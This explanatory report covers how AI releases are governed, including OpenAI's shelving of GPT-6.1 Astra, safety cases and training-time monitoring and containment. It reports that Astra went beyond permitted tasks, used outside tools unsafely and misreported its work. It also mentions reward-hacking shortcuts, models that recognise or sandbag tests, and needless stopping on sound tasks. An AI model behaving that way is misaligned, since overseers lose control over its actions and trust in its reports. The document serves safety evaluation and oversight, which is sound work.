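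Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework includes model evaluations, according to Business Standard. The documentation for the company's Gemini models reports content safety separately from advanced capabilities.

| Law or company | Mainly decided by capability | Where behaviour comes in | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Which models are covered; risk tiers | Finding sources of risk; reassessing the framework | EU AI Office; outside evaluators, with exemptions |
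| California's SB 53 | Thresholds in the published framework | Reporting serious deception by a model | The developer; the state receives incident reports |
| OpenAI | Risk tiers and the safeguards they require | Alignment standards for release | Internal advisory group and a board committee; four outside groups in a pilot |
| Anthropic | Tests for dangerous capabilities | Separate assessment of alignment | The company, which has pledged to embed outside evaluators |
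| Google DeepMind | Tests of advanced capabilities | Separate tests of content safety | Mostly in-house teams |

Companies still do much of this testing themselves, so in most rows the organisation that wants to release the model also produces the evidence. This matters more for behavioural results than for capability scores, because testers have more freedom to choose the scenario, prompt and judge in a behavioural test.

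### OpenAI's decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI said it had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model tended to go beyond its permitted tasks without checking back for instructions. In some tests it also failed to report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either point. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, adds that Astra did worse than the previous model on both evaluations.

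According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests*, the model also handled complex tasks better and was less prone to "model laziness", OpenAI's term for stopping before a task is complete. But it sometimes carried on without asking permission, and turned to outside tools or services even when this could be unsafe. Jain said it was hard to balance pushing through obstacles with staying within the permitted scope.

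If OpenAI had used only capability thresholds, it would have asked which tier GPT-6.1 Astra had reached in each category. If the tiers were the same as for the previous model, which it had already released, the same safeguards would have been enough. If the new model had reached a higher tier, OpenAI would have had to strengthen the safeguards. The model's habit of exceeding its permissions would not have been a reason to hold it back in either case. The loss-of-control tiers would not have changed this, because a model can misreport its work often and still be unable to evade detection reliably.

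OpenAI's comparison with the previous model is the kind of comparison that behavioural tests support best, because many faults in the tests would have affected both models. It is not foolproof, since one model may recognise the tests more often than the other. It also takes a lot of runs to find a small change. Suppose the old model exceeds its permissions in 5% of blocked tasks and the new one in 8%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, a tester needs about

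(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.03² ≈ 1,050

blocked tasks for each model. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to the chosen significance level and the 80% chance of detection. A developer that tried 100 tasks would probably see no clear difference and might conclude, wrongly, that nothing had changed.

The decision shows that a company can hold back a more capable model because of its behaviour, but it is weaker evidence that companies will do so consistently. The press reports give neither the two models' rates nor the level OpenAI would have accepted, so outsiders can't tell how close the decision was or apply the same standard to the next model. Publishing that level and the tests behind it would make both possible, but publishing the exact test cases would also make it easier to train models towards them.

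### Safety cases

A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Other safety-critical industries have long used them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for developers to explain why they think a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

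A small example shows where capability scores fit. Suppose an operator wants to claim that its document service will rarely invent a summary of a missing file. Each day, 1,000 of the files it receives are empty or contain something other than the document. A filter stops 95% of them, and in tests the model invented a summary for 2% of such files. The operator multiplies:

1,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 1 invented summary a day

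A reviewer should object that the 50 files that get past the filter aren't typical. They are probably the ones that look most like real documents, such as long login pages, so the model may also mistake them for real documents. If it invents a summary for 20% of them, that makes 10 invented summaries a day. The operator therefore needs to test the model on files that have already passed the filter. The model's score on sound documents supports the safety case's separate claim that the service is useful, but it doesn't help estimate either number in this calculation.

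On the day it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI proposed in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The paper calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and says they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power, because new and complex behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

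The proposed documentation covers alignment training, containment and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several of the measures. Developers would look for training tasks that reward cheating and track whether models recognise when they are being tested. If that recognition exceeded a set limit, the model could not progress further. Developers would also have their own models attack the isolated environments used in training, and would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do. A monitoring system would alert a person on call and automatically pause the affected run.

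Several of these measures deal directly with broken tasks. For example, repairing a faulty training task removes the kind of reward for forbidden shortcuts that OpenAI found in its training records after the Hugging Face breach.

OpenAI also proposes ways to challenge the safety case, 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. A member of another team would write a dissent looking for holes in it, and the training team would have to answer. Senior reviewers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would each have a veto. If someone found a problem that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw, the company would start a plan to pause all affected runs.

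The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't by themselves govern release. But in November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. A safety case depends more on isolation during training and more on the model's own behaviour after release, when the model has wider access, so behavioural evidence becomes more important at public release.

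All the reviewers with a veto work for the company. Outside scrutiny began with a pilot on 16 November, when OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi quotes the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. A team of six from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months and examine four claims that a capability score would not settle: that training did not encourage models to subvert their developers' intentions, that strong tests don't elicit such behaviour, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that monitoring would detect the reasoning behind it.

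Apollo will publish its methods and conclusions. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but cannot ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. thezvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of Sam Altman's pledge in September to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

Capability thresholds will probably keep a place in such schemes. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a proposal from 1 December for thresholds that several companies would share. Perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, would be one way to tell whether a model had reached a threshold. Once it had, the developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate, starting with how well people can monitor the model. The capability result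 would therefore determine when a developer must produce further evidence, and that evidence would concern behaviour and safeguards. The proposal leaves open where the threshold lies and how a developer would pass the check.

### A checklist for someone who has only capability scores

The table shows which claims a set of capability scores can support.

| Claim | Do the scores support it? |
|---|---|
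| The model will do well on sound tasks like those in the test | Yes, if the tasks really are similar |
| The model can't carry out a particular harmful task | Yes, if it scored very low with strong elicitation and the same tools |
| The model needs safeguards against misuse | Yes, a high score on a dangerous skill is reason enough |
| The model will say so when a document is missing | No |
| An agent will stay within its permissions when it is blocked | No |
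| The new model is safer to use than the old one | No, even if every score has risen |

If the release depends on one of the last three claims, the reviewer should send these questions back to the developer:

1. Which tools, permissions and instructions did the model have in the tests, and how will these differ in use?
2. How hard did the testers try to get its best performance, and did they look for signs that it was holding back?
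3. How often does it behave badly when the input is missing or damaged, the task is impossible, the permitted route is blocked, or the instructions conflict?
4. How often does it stop or give a warning when a similar task is perfectly sound?
5. How many runs support each rate, and how far does the rate move when the testers change the wording or state the purpose of the test?
6. How did the previous model do on the same tests, and how did it behave in real use?
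7. Who designed and marked the tests, and could they publish an unfavourable result?

The answers may take months, and some developers will have none. The reviewer can still allow a limited release if the conditions on that release make up for some of the missing evidence.

Withholding permissions is usually the most useful condition. An agent that has no right to delete files or send e-mail can't normally do either by mistake, so the inability argument applies to the whole system even though it doesn't apply to the model. This assumes the agent can't get the permission some other way, which is reasonable for a simple summariser but not for an agent that scores highly at attacking software, as the Hugging Face breach showed.

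The operator should also check for common faults before giving the model the task. A short program can consistently reject an empty file or a forty-page report that arrives with only two pages. For faults that get through, the instructions should name the forbidden shortcuts and give the model a clear way to report that it can't continue. This combination worked best in Matter's experiments.

The approval should cover only the tools and permissions that the developer tested. If the operator wants to add an e-mail account, it should first repeat the tests of blocked and impossible tasks with the account connected.

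Finally, the operator can release the model in stages and check a random sample of its work, including a separate sample of broken tasks. By the rule of three, the operator would need to see about 300 broken tasks without a failure to claim that the model mishandles fewer than 1% of them. If 1% of all tasks are broken, that means running about 30,000 tasks. Before the first stage, the reviewer should write down what failure rate would end the release and who has the authority to end it. The operator must also be able to stop the system quickly. OpenAI halted the training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days in September, then built a control that it says can cut off output to its research workloads within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.
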